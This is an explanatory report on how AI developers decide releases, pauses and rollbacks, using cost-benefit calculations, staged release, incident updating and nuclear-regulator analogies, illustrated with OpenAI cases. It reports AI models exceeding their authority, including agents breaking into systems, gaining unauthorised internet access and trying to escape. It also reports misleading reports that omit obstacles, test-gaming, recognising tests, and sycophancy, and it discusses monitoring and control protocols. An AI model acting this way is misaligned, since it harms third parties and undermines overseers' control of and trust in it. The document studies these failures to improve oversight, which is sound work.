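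A forecast with no track record should not replace a base rate from comparable cases, though an alarming forecast is still a reason to investigate. After major changes to a simulation, its track record is weaker evidence of how accurate its new forecasts will be. OpenAI's launch card implied a forecast harassment rate of 46.6 for GPT-5.4. The team later changed the simulation to make it more realistic, which lowered the forecast to 36.5. The actual rate was 63.4, so the older version was more accurate for this behaviour.

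## Making the release decision

Once a developer has both estimates for a candidate model, it has four options. It can release the model to everyone. It can mitigate first by fixing a fault or adding a safeguard. It can stage the release, giving the model to a small share of users and expanding access only if the results are acceptable. Or it can hold the model back without setting a new release date.

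### The order of work

The developer should start by separating frequent, reversible harms from rare, severe ones. The model's lies about tools happen every day, but the developer can stop them by withdrawing or repairing the model. A cyberattack aided by the model may never happen, but if one does, withdrawing the model will not undo it.

For each frequent harm, the developer computes a break-even rate for each measure it could take, then compares the base rate and the forecast with that rate. If one is above the break-even rate and the other is below, the developer has to decide how far to trust each one, or get more evidence. For each severe harm, the developer decides which safeguards to require. One severe harm without adequate safeguards is enough to hold back a model that does well on everything else.

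Finally, the developer should record the losses it assumed, the reference class, both estimates, which estimate it followed and why, and what evidence would have changed the decision. Kaur recommends registering the harm categories and decision criteria beforehand.

### A worked case

The rates in this case are OpenAI's for lying about tools, and the costs are invented. A developer expects 300 million turns of use, and each incident does $2 of harm. Its engineers can remove 80% of incidents with a fix that costs $800,000 in delay. By the earlier formula for partial protection, the fix is worthwhile if the rate is above

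800,000 / (0.8 × 2 × 300,000,000) = 0.00167, or 167 per 100,000 turns.

The table gives the total cost of each choice at three rates. The cost of fixing first includes the harm from the 20% of incidents that would still occur.

| Rate per 100,000 turns | Incidents without the fix | Cost of releasing now | Cost of fixing first | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65.0 (previous model) | 195,000 | $390,000 | $878,000 | Release |
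| 198.2 (forecast) | 594,600 | $1,189,000 | $1,038,000 | Fix |
| 206.8 (outcome) | 620,400 | $1,241,000 | $1,048,000 | Fix |

A developer that used the old rate would have released the model without the fix, which would have cost it about $193,000 more than fixing it. But the case for fixing was weaker at the release meeting, when the true rate was unknown. If the true rate had been 65, the fix would have wasted $488,000, while if the forecast had been exactly right, it would have saved only $151,000. A developer that thinks one of these two rates must be correct should therefore fix the model only if it is at least 76% confident in the forecast. Allowing for the forecast's usual error raises the expected rate to about 238 and lowers the required confidence to about 59%.

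The published record offers some support for that much confidence. Among the earlier forecasts that Williams and colleagues list by behaviour, three predicted a rise of at least 1.5× over the old rate. All three were too low, but they were closer to the outcome than the old rate was. Counting them as three independent successes gives a Jeffreys estimate of 88% that the next such warning will also be closer than the old rate. But they all concern disallowed content in GPT-5.1, and OpenAI made them in retrospect, so they could count as only one success, which gives 75%. The case for fixing first is fair, but it is based on very little evidence.

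### Varying the costs

The table changes one assumption at a time and keeps the others as they were.

| Assumption | Value in the example | Both estimates favour fixing | Only the forecast favours fixing | Both favour release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of delay | $800,000 | Below $312,000 | $312,000 to $951,000 | Above $951,000 |
| Harm per incident | $2 | Above $5.13 | $1.68 to $5.13 | Below $1.68 |
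| Turns of use | 300 million | Above 769 million | 252 to 769 million | Below 252 million |
| Share of incidents removed | 80% | Never | Above 67% | Below 67% |

The forecast's case for fixing the model is sensitive to the estimated harm per incident. If each incident did $1.60 of harm instead of $2, the developer should release the model even if the forecast was exactly right. The developer may therefore learn more from an hour checking the $2 figure than from an hour arguing about the forecast.

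The developer should also check whether one delay would let engineers fix several faults, because it pays for the delay only once. With the same costs, fixing fabricated facts is the better choice at the old rate (267.7), but releasing is better at the forecast rate (127.2). Suppose the engineers could remove 80% of these incidents during the same delay. Fixing both faults would then save about $1.60 million using the old rates and $1.56 million using the forecasts. Both totals are well above $800,000, so the developer should delay the release whichever estimates it uses, even though they would lead to different decisions about each behaviour alone.

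### Staged release

If the estimates still disagree, the developer can release the model to a few users and count the incidents. Suppose the first stage covers 700,000 turns, about the size of the sample OpenAI used to measure GPT-5.4. The developer would expect 455 lies about tools if the old rate is right and 1,387 if the forecast is right. At the break-even rate, there would be 1,167.

Random variation around the two expected counts would typically be only about 21 and 37 incidents, so the result would almost certainly indicate the correct choice. At the rate OpenAI later observed, the developer would have counted about 1,448 incidents and decided to fix the model. At $2 each, those incidents would have caused less than $3,000 of harm.

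The main drawback of staging is the delay. If a two-week delay costs the $800,000, each day costs about $57,000. Whatever odds the developer gives the two rates, learning which is right would save it at most about $116,000 on average, so it should not make the other users wait more than about two days. A smaller stage of 80,000 turns may be enough, because the developer would expect either 52 or 159 incidents, depending on which rate is right, and the break-even count is 133. But a stage lasting only a few hours could miss differences in how people use the model at weekends.

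The developer should choose the first users at random, because volunteers may use the model differently from everyone else. The developer should also lower the break-even count for 700,000 turns from 1,167 to 933 if its grader detects only 80% of lies.

A stage can also reveal mistakes in the forecasting method. In 700,000 turns, the developer would have seen about 246 cases of calculator hacking instead of the 12 that OpenAI's forecast implied. That difference would be a reason to distrust the simulation's other forecasts about tools.

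All this depends on the harm being reversible and quick to detect. Users who become emotionally dependent on a model may show no sign of it until long after the stage has ended, so a low count of such cases is not a good reason to expand the release.

### Why staging fails for severe harms

Suppose a model causes a $1 million loss once in every 10 million turns (invented figures). The developer should expect 30 losses over 300 million turns, but a release stage of 700,000 turns has a 93% chance of containing none. By the rule of three, the developer would need about 30 million turns to have a 95% chance of seeing one, so it would have to let the harm happen in order to measure it.

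Releasing the model to fewer people does not make each incident less serious. A random 1% of users would include about 1% of would-be attackers, but one attacker might be enough to cause a disaster. Other attackers may wait until the model is available to everyone. If an attacker uses the model to steal medical records, withdrawing the model will not get them back.

For these harms, the developer can offer the most dangerous functions only to users it has vetted. This protects people, but it gives less evidence about misuse than an ordinary release stage would, because the developer has chosen users who are unlikely to attack anyone. It mostly shows how useful the functions are and how often safeguards interrupt legitimate work.

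Evidence about misuse has to come from the methods for rare harms described earlier, such as skilled attacks and event chains. Kaur recommends that when a harm is too rare for clean tests to rule out, the developer should say so and name the other evidence it relies on.

### Expected cost, capability thresholds and "cannot rule out"

A developer can use three kinds of rule to decide when the risk of severe harm requires safeguards. An expected-cost rule compares the expected harm the safeguards would prevent with what they cost. A capability threshold requires safeguards once tests show the model can do something dangerous, however likely anyone is to misuse it. A "cannot rule out" rule requires safeguards until the developer has good evidence that the model lacks the capability.

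The following example uses invented figures. If a model can carry out advanced cyberattacks and has no special safeguards, there is a 5% chance that someone will use it to do $2 billion of damage. Safeguards cost $4 million and remove 90% of that risk, so they prevent an expected $90 million of damage if the model has the capability. They are worthwhile if the chance that the model has the capability is above 4/90, or about 4.4%.

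Suppose the developer thinks there is a 10% chance that the model has the capability, but no test has demonstrated it. The expected-cost rule requires the safeguards, but the capability threshold does not. If the developer's estimate is 2% instead, the expected-cost rule no longer requires them, but a "cannot rule out" rule still would if it counts a capability as ruled out only when its probability is below 1%.

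The more cautious rule may still be reasonable, because the 5% is a guess. If the true figure were 50%, the safeguards would be worthwhile whenever the chance of the capability was above 0.44%. By acting at 1%, the developer risks wasting $4 million but protects itself against a large error in its estimate.

The case for capability thresholds is that it is much easier to test what a model can do than how often people will misuse it. Kaur points out that one reproduced success can be strong evidence. If a test wrongly indicates the capability only 1% of the time, a success multiplies the odds that the model has it by about 100, raising a 10% probability to 92%. A test that finds nothing hardly changes the odds if a model with the capability would rarely display it.

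That asymmetry is a problem for a "cannot rule out" rule, because once the developer suspects a capability, further tests of the same kind may never remove the suspicion. If the developer has not said what would rule the capability out, it will have to either keep the safeguards forever or drop them without a clear reason. A stated probability, such as the 1% in the example, would let others see how cautious the rule is.

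### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI tightened security around its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, before it was sure that the model met a capability threshold, as a "cannot rule out" rule would require. On 18 August 2026, OpenAI reported in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it had preliminary evidence that Astra might reach the Critical level for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework, which classifies dangerous capabilities. According to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026), OpenAI then imposed stricter security on work involving Astra, including isolated test environments and limits on network access.

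By 1 September, OpenAI had concluded that Astra met the threshold. OpenAI's *Safety overview* explains that Astra, if it has suitable tools and access, needs no step-by-step human direction to discover new vulnerabilities in a wide range of well-defended systems and work out how to attack them. OpenAI still released Astra to the public on 3 September, so meeting the threshold determined which safeguards the model needed but did not prevent its release.

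The public version could do defensive work such as reviewing code for security flaws, but OpenAI blocked it from creating exploits, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*. The company planned to give advanced cyber functions first to a group of testers and then to more defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI warned the safeguards might wrongly interrupt legitimate tasks, including work unrelated to cybersecurity.

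The published evidence included test scores and comparisons with earlier models. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench and 42.4% on ExploitGym, two tests of exploiting software flaws. The UK's AI Security Institute tested it in simulated cyber scenarios before release. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that Astra completed an unauthorised attack on a software supply chain in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

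By that measure, Astra was more than four times as likely to misbehave as the earlier model. But in OpenAI's coding simulation, described earlier, Astra drew about half as many serious flags as Sol. Both results could be accurate, because the tests differed. The institute used cyber scenarios with OpenAI's standard safeguards switched off, and it noted that the models might have realised they were in a simulation. OpenAI mostly simulated ordinary work. A developer forecasting Astra's behaviour from Sol's rate would expect more misbehaviour if it used the institute's comparison and less if it used OpenAI's.

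None of these figures is the probability that the released model will cause or enable a serious attack. OpenAI did not need that probability to apply its threshold, which concerns what the model can do. But without it, or at least a range, outsiders cannot judge whether the safeguards reduced the risk enough to justify the release.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September, OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised scope or for how it told users about its work. It had done worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations, but The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety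 Concerns* notes that the original news report did not name the evaluations.

Here the previous model's results were at least part of the standard for release. Whether the delay was worthwhile also depends on how much worse the new model was and what users lost by waiting. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the new model was less likely to give up on difficult tasks, and that OpenAI had to weigh this persistence against the risk of unauthorised actions.

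The press reports give no failure rates for GPT-6.1 Astra, no probability of harm and no numerical value for the bar. The decision may well have been right. An agent that exceeds its authority could permanently delete data, which is a reason to hold it back instead of trying it on a few users. But OpenAI never released the model, so nobody can check the company's judgement against results from public use.

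### Developments since October

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and a smaller model, GPT-6.2 Sol, on 17 November. The delay after GPT-6.1's planned October launch was therefore about two and a half to seven weeks. OpenAI had also paused training of its most capable models in September after one of them gained unauthorised internet access. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that training resumed on 1 October, after the company blocked internet access and fixed flaws that its agents found while trying to escape.

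Both GPT-6.2 models reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) describes a test using recently disclosed flaws in Google's Chrome browser and its V8 engine. GPT-6.2 Astra ran code of its choice in 53.5% of attempts, compared with 31.5% for GPT-6 Astra. No model succeeded against a fully protected target. OpenAI mitigated first by tightening the default restrictions, even though it acknowledged that this would hinder some legitimate security research and make the new models less useful than GPT-6 Astra for permitted cyber tasks.

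OpenAI's treatment of the models' honesty is harder to interpret. It had held back GPT-6.1 Astra partly because of how the model reported its work. The GPT-6.2 models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave known obstacles out of their reports, but OpenAI released them while it investigated the cause. The fault may have been smaller or less harmful this time, or OpenAI may have given more weight to the benefits of release. Outsiders could have told these explanations apart if OpenAI had published a break-even rate and a measured rate for each model.

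GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra did, although the two performed similarly on most alignment evaluations. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, argues that evaluations are likely to become more misleading over time, so similar scores suggest that alignment has worsened. If models behave better when they recognise a test, he is right, and a rule that allows release whenever the new model scores no worse than the old one will become less strict with each release. Deployment simulation would be a better basis for such a rule as long as models cannot distinguish it from real use. OpenAI's published comparison of the two used GPT-5.2, and a developer would need to repeat it for each new model.

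## Deciding how to respond to an incident

After release, a developer gets evidence from real users every hour, but harm accumulates while it waits for more. The developer can reverse some responses, such as switching off a feature, but it cannot retrieve data that an attacker has copied. When harms are frequent, the incident count soon matters more than the forecast, but the developer may have to act on a rare, severe harm before it has confirmed any incidents.

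### Updating a rate as incidents arrive

A developer can start from its pre-release estimate of a frequent harm and update it as incidents come in. The usual method describes the uncertain rate with a gamma distribution, a curve that covers only positive numbers. It assumes that the counts follow a Poisson distribution, as they do when incidents happen independently at a steady rate. The gamma prior, which represents the estimate before any new data, has a shape a and an exposure b, and its mean is a/b. After K incidents in N turns, the updated rate is

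(a + K)/(b + N).

The prior therefore has the same effect as earlier data with a incidents in b turns. A larger shape means more trust in the forecast.

Suppose the forecast was 20 incidents per 100,000 turns, and the new model causes 25 in its first 50,000 turns. Rolling it back pays if the rate is above 40, a figure that already allows for incidents under the old model. (All these figures are invented.)

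| Shape of prior | Equivalent earlier data | Updated rate per 100,000 | Cheaper action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 incidents in 10,000 turns | 45 | Roll back |
| 5 | 5 incidents in 25,000 turns | 40 | Either |
| 20 | 20 incidents in 100,000 turns | 30 | Keep the model |

The forecast and the incidents are the same in every row, so the decision depends only on how much the developer trusts the forecast. The developer should base that trust on how accurate its past forecasts were. A median error of 1.5×, which OpenAI reported for its forecasts, corresponds to a shape between 2 and 3, so a developer with that record should roll the model back. A shape of 20 would be reasonable only if the median error were about 1.2×.

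The choice of prior matters less as the incident count grows. If incidents continue at 50 per 100,000 turns, even the strong prior gives an updated rate of 40 per 100,000 after 200,000 turns in total. Over the extra 150,000 turns, the developer would have 75 incidents, when 60 would have been enough to justify the rollback. At the earlier figure of $40 an incident, the 15 additional incidents mean that trusting the forecast too much would cost the developer $600. When a product is busy and the harm is minor, the choice of prior is therefore hardly worth debating.

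More seriously, incidents may not be independent. If the 25 incidents came from a few people repeating the same request, and the design effect was 5, they would be about as informative as 5 incidents in 10,000 turns. With the weak prior, the updated rate would then be 35, and the developer should keep the model. Complaints are also a poor substitute for a graded random sample, because news coverage can prompt thousands of people to look for the same fault.

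### A rare, severe alert

Counting does not help with a harm that may happen only once. Suppose a monitor raises an alert that someone may be using a coding agent to steal customers' data. In the past, 1 in 10,000 such alerts proved real. The on-duty team then finds a pattern in the logs that is 100 times as probable in a real breach as in a false alarm. A breach could cost $100 million, and a pause that would prevent it costs $400,000, or 0.4% of the loss. (These figures are invented too.)

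The prior odds of a breach are 1 to 9,999. Multiplying them by the likelihood ratio of 100 gives odds of 100 to 9,999, a probability of 0.99%. The expected loss without a pause is about $990,000, more than twice the cost of pausing. The developer should therefore pause, even though there is a 99% chance that there was no breach.

A team that used only the base rate would put the expected loss at $10,000 and carry on. If it instead ignored the base rate and started from even odds, it would be 99% sure of a breach. It would correctly pause here, but it would also pause on much weaker evidence, even though a pause is worthwhile only if the likelihood ratio is above about 40.

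The team can estimate the denominator of that ratio from the share of past false alarms that showed the same pattern. It will have few real breaches to study, so it can estimate the numerator by staging mock ones. If the pattern appears in 50% of mock breaches and 0.5% of false alarms, the ratio is 100. Two monitoring tools that each give a ratio of 10 also give 100 together, but only if their errors are independent. If the second tool just reads the first tool's output, the ratio is still 10 and the probability is 0.1%, too low to justify a pause.

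The pause also has to come early enough, because stopping the agent after the attacker has copied most of the data prevents only part of the loss. In this example, the pause is worthwhile only if it prevents at least 40% of the loss. The developer should warn its staff beforehand that about 99 in 100 such pauses will be unnecessary.

### Acting now or waiting

The calculation above compares pausing with never pausing. A developer usually has another option, which is to investigate first. Jewson, Scher and Messori (2020), in *Decide Now or Wait for the Next Forecast?*, extend the cost-loss rule to this choice. In their example, the organiser of a Saturday event can cancel cheaply on Thursday, or wait for Friday's better weather forecast and perhaps have to cancel at a higher price. The organiser should cancel on Thursday if

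C_now < p′ × C_later + (1 − p′) × p̂ × L.

C_now and C_later are the costs of cancelling on each day, and L is the loss if bad weather stops the event. The probability that Friday's forecast will be bad enough to justify cancelling is p′. If it isn't, p̂ is the probability that the weather turns out bad anyway. (The inequality printed in the preprint lacks a minus sign, but the derivation leads to this version.)

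If acting later would lead to no more harm than acting now, it is better to wait, because the developer can still act and will know more. But an incident usually does more harm while the developer waits.

Suppose an hour's review of the logs would flag 90% of real breaches and 10% of false alarms. If the current probability of a breach is 1%, the review will flag 10.8% of such alerts, and about 0.11% of those it clears will be real breaches. Waiting for the review has an expected cost of $143,200, made up of $43,200 for later pauses and $100,000 in losses from breaches the review misses. Pausing now would cost $400,000, so the developer should wait, even though the probability of a breach is above its action threshold.

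That assumes a real breach does no damage during the hour. If a fraction h of the damage happens in that hour, waiting costs an extra $900,000 × h on average, and pausing immediately is cheaper when h is above about 29%.

The best choice may be a short pause. Stopping the agent for only the hour of the review, at a cost of $40,000, is better than leaving it running if a real breach would do more than about 4% of its damage in that hour. A quick way to stop and restart a system is therefore valuable, because it lets the developer act on weak evidence and reverse the decision at little cost.

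The method requires the developer to know how much the next estimate is likely to improve on the present one. Jewson and colleagues could calculate this for temperature forecasts, which have long records. Their rule led to better decisions overall than three simpler strategies, although the best of those did better for some combinations of costs. An AI developer could start by recording how often reviewing the logs changes the first verdict on an alert.

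When OpenAI's monitoring system detects a likely violation of a critical security boundary during training or internal tests, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to stop the activity unless they can show conclusively within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This rule puts the burden of proof on anyone who wants to continue, which makes sense when a missed breach does far more harm than a needless pause. But OpenAI also allows up to 30 minutes for the alert to go out, so an hour could pass between the first sign of trouble and the pause. Whether that is fast enough depends on how much damage an agent could do in that time.

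### Lifting a pause

A developer should resume when the expected harm from resuming is lower than the cost of staying paused until the next estimate. Money already spent on the pause does not count toward that cost. This reverses the rule for pausing, but the probability now applies to the repaired system.

If the log review in the example had been suspicious, the probability of a breach would have risen to 8.3%. Suppose that staying paused would cost another $400,000. To bring the probability below 0.4%, the developer would need evidence that is about 23 times as likely if the alert is false as if it is real. The developer should decide what evidence would be enough when it pauses, because pressure to accept weaker evidence will grow with each day of lost work.

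A fall in incidents after a fix is weaker evidence that the fix worked than it seems. Suppose, using invented figures, that a behaviour causes an average of 20 incidents a week, the underlying rate never changes, and engineers intervene whenever a week has 30 or more. Chance alone will produce such a week about once a year. Those weeks average between 31 and 32 incidents, and the weeks after them average 20. The engineers will therefore see incidents fall by more than a third on average even if their fix did nothing, an effect statisticians call regression to the mean.

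The updated rate already accounts for this effect, so the developer should compare the new count with what that rate predicts. In the earlier example, there were 25 incidents in the first 50,000 turns. Even without a fix, the developer should expect only 15 in the next 50,000 turns under the strong prior, and 22 or 23 under the weak prior. Under the weak prior, a count of 15 or fewer would still occur about one time in seven without a fix.

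Incident counts can also make a fix look less effective than it is. If the developer improves monitoring at the same time, it may record more incidents even though fewer are happening. For a frequent, minor harm, the developer can avoid both problems by applying the fix to a random half of traffic and comparing incident counts between the halves over the same week.

After a rare incident, a month without a recurrence is weak evidence that the fix worked, and nobody would want to test the fix by withholding it from half the users. The developer has to recreate the conditions that led to the incident and check that the failure no longer occurs, but this tests only the route to failure that the developer already knows about.

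### The GPT-4o rollback

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, because it had made the model sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the model not only flattered users but validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

Before the launch, OpenAI's offline evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update in an A/B test, which compares two versions of a product, seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. Staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy for some time, but the launch process included no evaluation for it. OpenAI weighed the testers' unease against the favourable numbers and decided to launch.

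The A/B test should have carried little weight in judging whether the update was sycophantic. People often like flattery, so users would probably have approved of the update either way. The likelihood ratio was therefore close to 1, and a larger sample would not have changed that.

The testers' unease was a kind of forecast, though nobody had expressed it as a probability. Suppose 5% of updates have a serious fault, and testers feel uneasy about 60% of those and 20% of the others (invented figures). Their unease then raises the probability of a serious fault from 5% to about 14%. If another week of testing would reliably find the fault, and the delay would do a tenth as much harm as a bad launch, the developer should delay. But if testers feel uneasy about half of the updates without a serious fault, the probability rises only to about 6%, and the developer should launch. OpenAI has not published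 how often its testers had doubts about updates that turned out well. Without that record, being right this time could make the testers seem more reliable than they are.

OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and completed it on Friday. It watched early usage and feedback for two days, and by Sunday it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) reports widespread complaints that the model supported even delusions and destructive ideas. Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours because it wanted to avoid causing new faults.

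Using a quick, partial fix while preparing a slower, complete one was sensible. The two days of watching are harder to defend. Waiting is useful if the next estimate will be better, but OpenAI had no measure of sycophancy, so it was mostly waiting for complaints. Meanwhile, many people were exposed, since OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* puts ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people a week.

OpenAI has since promised to block launches over issues such as deception or personality, even if the evidence is only qualitative and A/B tests look good. It also said it would add tests for sycophancy. It did not say how much unease among testers would be enough to block a launch. The company could make the promise more precise by asking each tester before every launch how likely such a problem is, then scoring the answers afterwards.

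### OpenAI's training pauses in 2026

OpenAI introduced its pauses in the summer of 2026 because its agents had broken into another company's systems during a security evaluation, and because it had the early evidence, described above, about Astra's cyber capabilities. The incident was direct evidence that the company's safeguards during testing could fail. Astra had played no part in it, so the evidence about that model was a forecast. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported on 7 August that OpenAI would slow the model's development until it had suitable safeguards, and that this might be the first time a leading AI company had committed to doing so over cyber risks.

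Astra's own record was a poor guide to its risk, for reasons the company could identify beforehand. The record showed no incidents, so a developer looking only at it would have found no reason to slow down. But it covered very little use, and Astra was more capable than the models that had caused the trouble.

Immediately after the incident, OpenAI stopped its most advanced models from running in research systems where they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a restricted way of running code, then decided case by case which workloads could safely resume. It also paused reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding good results, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. It kept its largest planned run on hold while it trained at a smaller scale and gathered evidence about the models' behaviour. OpenAI restarted that run on 28 August,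 once its new safety and security requirements were in place, but kept some smaller experiments on hold.

Resuming in stages limits the damage if the new safeguards fail, and it provides evidence about whether they work before the riskiest work restarts. OpenAI also moved safety research to the new environments first. This reduces one drawback of a full pause, which also stops the work that might make it safe to continue.

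The available figures cover only part of the cost. Experts quoted in Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) estimated that OpenAI had probably spent $4 million to $15 million on computing to investigate the incident. If a future incident could cost $1 billion (an invented figure), the investigation would justify that spending by reducing the chance of such an incident by at least 0.4 to 1.5 percentage points, depending on the amount spent. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of running the monitored models, and that expense continues after the pause ends. OpenAI has not published the cost of the delay or the probability of harm it was trying to reduce.

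Anthropic reached a different conclusion about its own models. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic said its most capable models would not require a pause if the safeguards in its 186-page report were followed. Anthropic could still be using the same threshold for action as OpenAI, because a pause is worth less when existing safeguards have removed most of the risk. Outsiders would need both companies' estimates to know whether they disagreed about the danger, the safeguards or the downsides of pausing.

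OpenAI tested whether Astra would repeat the earlier failure by giving models very hard tasks in a simulation and checking whether they attacked the surrounding systems instead of solving the task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack them in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. This is useful evidence about the known failure, but it compares two models, so it does not show how much the new security measures achieved. The test is also narrow. In the UK AI Security Institute's scenarios, described earlier, Astra was more likely than Sol to carry out an unauthorised attack.

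The unauthorised internet access that led to the September pause shows that the August requirements were incomplete. But closer monitoring uncovers more incidents, so a second pause does not by itself show that the models were becoming more dangerous.

### How the US nuclear regulator chooses a response

OpenAI has not published a scale that links the estimated severity of an incident to the size of its response. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has one for reactors, based on conditional core damage probability. This is the chance that the reactor's core would have been damaged, given what happened and which equipment was out of service. The agency can then base its response to a near miss on how close the reactor came to core damage, even if nobody was hurt.

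The NRC (2023) directive for investigating incidents uses a probability scale that runs from below 1 in a million to above 1 in 1,000. At the low end, the agency may send no extra inspectors. As the probability rises, it can choose a special inspection, a larger augmented team or, for the most serious events, an independent investigation team. The ranges for these responses overlap so that officials can account for uncertainty in the estimate.

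The agency also specifies who decides. Under NRC's *Reactive Inspection Decision Basis for Power Reactors* (2023), since revised, a regional office must contact headquarters promptly if the probability is 1 in 100,000 or higher. When an event falls between the two strongest responses, the agency's executive director for operations chooses between them. Staff normally file the decision and its reasons within seven days of the event.

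The NRC's staff calculate this probability only if an event meets certain criteria, such as the loss of a safety function. If their models cannot give a usable estimate, they base their recommendation on the criteria and what they know about the event. Some events, including an intrusion into a plant's protected area, justify considering the strongest response without any calculation.

For example, a storm in August 2020 cut off the outside power supply to the Duane Arnold nuclear plant in Iowa, and operators took about 25 hours to restore it to the safety systems. The core was not damaged, but NRC (2021) put the conditional probability of damage at 8 in 10,000. The NRC attributed about 35% of that probability to the most likely route to damage, in which both emergency generators and two cooling systems fail and operators cannot restore power within 30 minutes.

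That analysis was not final until March 2021, but the agency could not wait for it. The NRC's *Public Meeting on Risk Insights Associated with DAEC Derecho* shows that an inspector was on site within an hour of the storm and that staff had evaluated the required response by the next day. When the NRC considered whether other plants faced a similar risk, it first checked whether any needed to shut down immediately, then did a detailed analysis.

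An AI developer could rank its own near misses in the same way. In the earlier data-loss example, access controls failed to stop 5% of unauthorised deletions, and 10% of customers had no usable backup (both figures are invented). If an agent attempts a deletion, the conditional probability of permanent loss is 0.5%. If the attempt gets past the access controls, it rises to 10%. An incident in which only a backup saved the data therefore deserves a much stronger response than one in which the access controls blocked the deletion, even though neither customer lost anything. The developer's figures will be less reliable than the NRC's, which come from detailed models of each plant, so the ranges for its responses should overlap more.

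The NRC uses its scale to decide how thoroughly to investigate, whereas an AI developer also has to decide whether to stop. But the NRC does have a rule for restarting. After an event serious enough for an independent investigation team, NRC officials consult on whether the operator's decision to resume is acceptable, and the executive director has to agree.

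## Checking forecasts made by the company that wants to release

Staff at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission estimate how close a reactor came to damage. An AI developer, by contrast, usually forecasts the risk from its own model, measures how often the harm then occurs, and makes money from the release. Outsiders can't simply ignore its forecast, because the developer also has the best data.

They can, however, give the forecast less weight. Suppose a neutral forecaster would publish a reassuring forecast for 90% of safe models and 30% of unsafe ones, while the company, under commercial pressure, would do so for 98% and 60% (all figures are invented). A reassuring forecast from the neutral forecaster cuts the odds that a model is unsafe to a third of their earlier value, but one from the company cuts them only to about three-fifths. An alarming forecast is stronger evidence when it comes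 from the company, because the company would seldom raise a false alarm. It multiplies the odds by 20, compared with 7 for the neutral forecaster.

### Where the interest can enter

A company's interest can affect its forecasts even if everyone is honest, because people tend to check disappointing results more carefully than welcome ones.

A company can make a dangerous behaviour's rise harder to see by grouping it with a milder one. If a mild fault falls from 240 to 200 per 100,000 turns while a dangerous one rises from 5 to 15 (invented figures), the rate for a single category containing both falls from 245 to 215. A company can also leave a product out of its forecasts. Williams and colleagues studied only Thinking models, so their results do not cover GPT-5.4 Pro, which OpenAI released on the same day as GPT-5.4 Thinking.

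The graders in that study ran on GPT-5 Thinking, another OpenAI model. Comparing forecasts with outcomes would not reveal a blind spot that affected both.

The counting period matters because rates vary from week to week. If the standard deviation of fortnightly rates is 20% of their average (an invented figure), the lowest of four fortnights will typically be about 21% below that average. A company that chose the period after seeing the data could therefore report a fall of a fifth when the underlying rate had not changed.

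Biased cost estimates are probably the hardest to detect. Staff whose bonuses depend on a launch have a reason to overestimate the cost of delay and underestimate the harm. In the earlier coding-agent example, leaving out harm to other companies raised the action threshold from 5% to 20%, and counting incidents after release would not reveal the omission.

A company can also revise a forecast late or publish only part of the result. Such changes can be hard to judge even when the researchers disclose them, as with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 forecasts.

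### The three versions of the GPT-5.4 forecasts

Williams and colleagues filed their first forecasts with a public registry on 6 March 2026. On 20 April, after the model's release, they filed new forecasts from a more realistic simulation, keeping the same behaviours, counting period, hypotheses, scoring rule and statistical tests. They report that nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until 21 April. They then corrected two errors.

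The table gives the results at each stage. The score difference is the average per 100,000 turns, and a positive difference means the forecast did worse than the old rate.

| Version | Wins against old rate | Score difference | p-value against old rate | Wins against hard prompts | p-value against hard prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 March | 11 of 20 | +4.8 | 0.64 | 7 of 9 | 0.13 |
| 20 April | 12 of 20 | −7.8 | 0.20 | 8 of 9 | 0.006 |
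| Corrected | 11 of 20 | +3.2 | 0.66 | 6 of 9 | 0.047 |

A copying error put the registered rate of fabricated facts for GPT-5.2 at 74 per 100,000 turns instead of 267.7. With the wrong base rate, the forecast of 127.2 for GPT-5.4 looked like a correct warning of a rise, when it had predicted a large fall. The error could also have changed a decision, because a developer with a break-even rate of 200 would have protected users based on the correct GPT-5.2 rate but not the miscopied one.

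Recalculating the scores from the published rates shows that this one number accounts for the whole change from −7.8 to +3.2. The other error also favoured OpenAI's method, because it weakened the hard-prompt estimates. Two random errors would both favour the company a quarter of the time, so this is little evidence of bias. The team deserves credit for continuing to check results it would have liked to keep.

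The p-values do not show how much the April revision helped, because the paper is unclear about whether the March filing contained the same copying error. If it did not, the revision improved the score difference only from +4.8 to +3.2. If the March filing did contain the error, its corrected figure would be about +15.9, so the revision helped a great deal.

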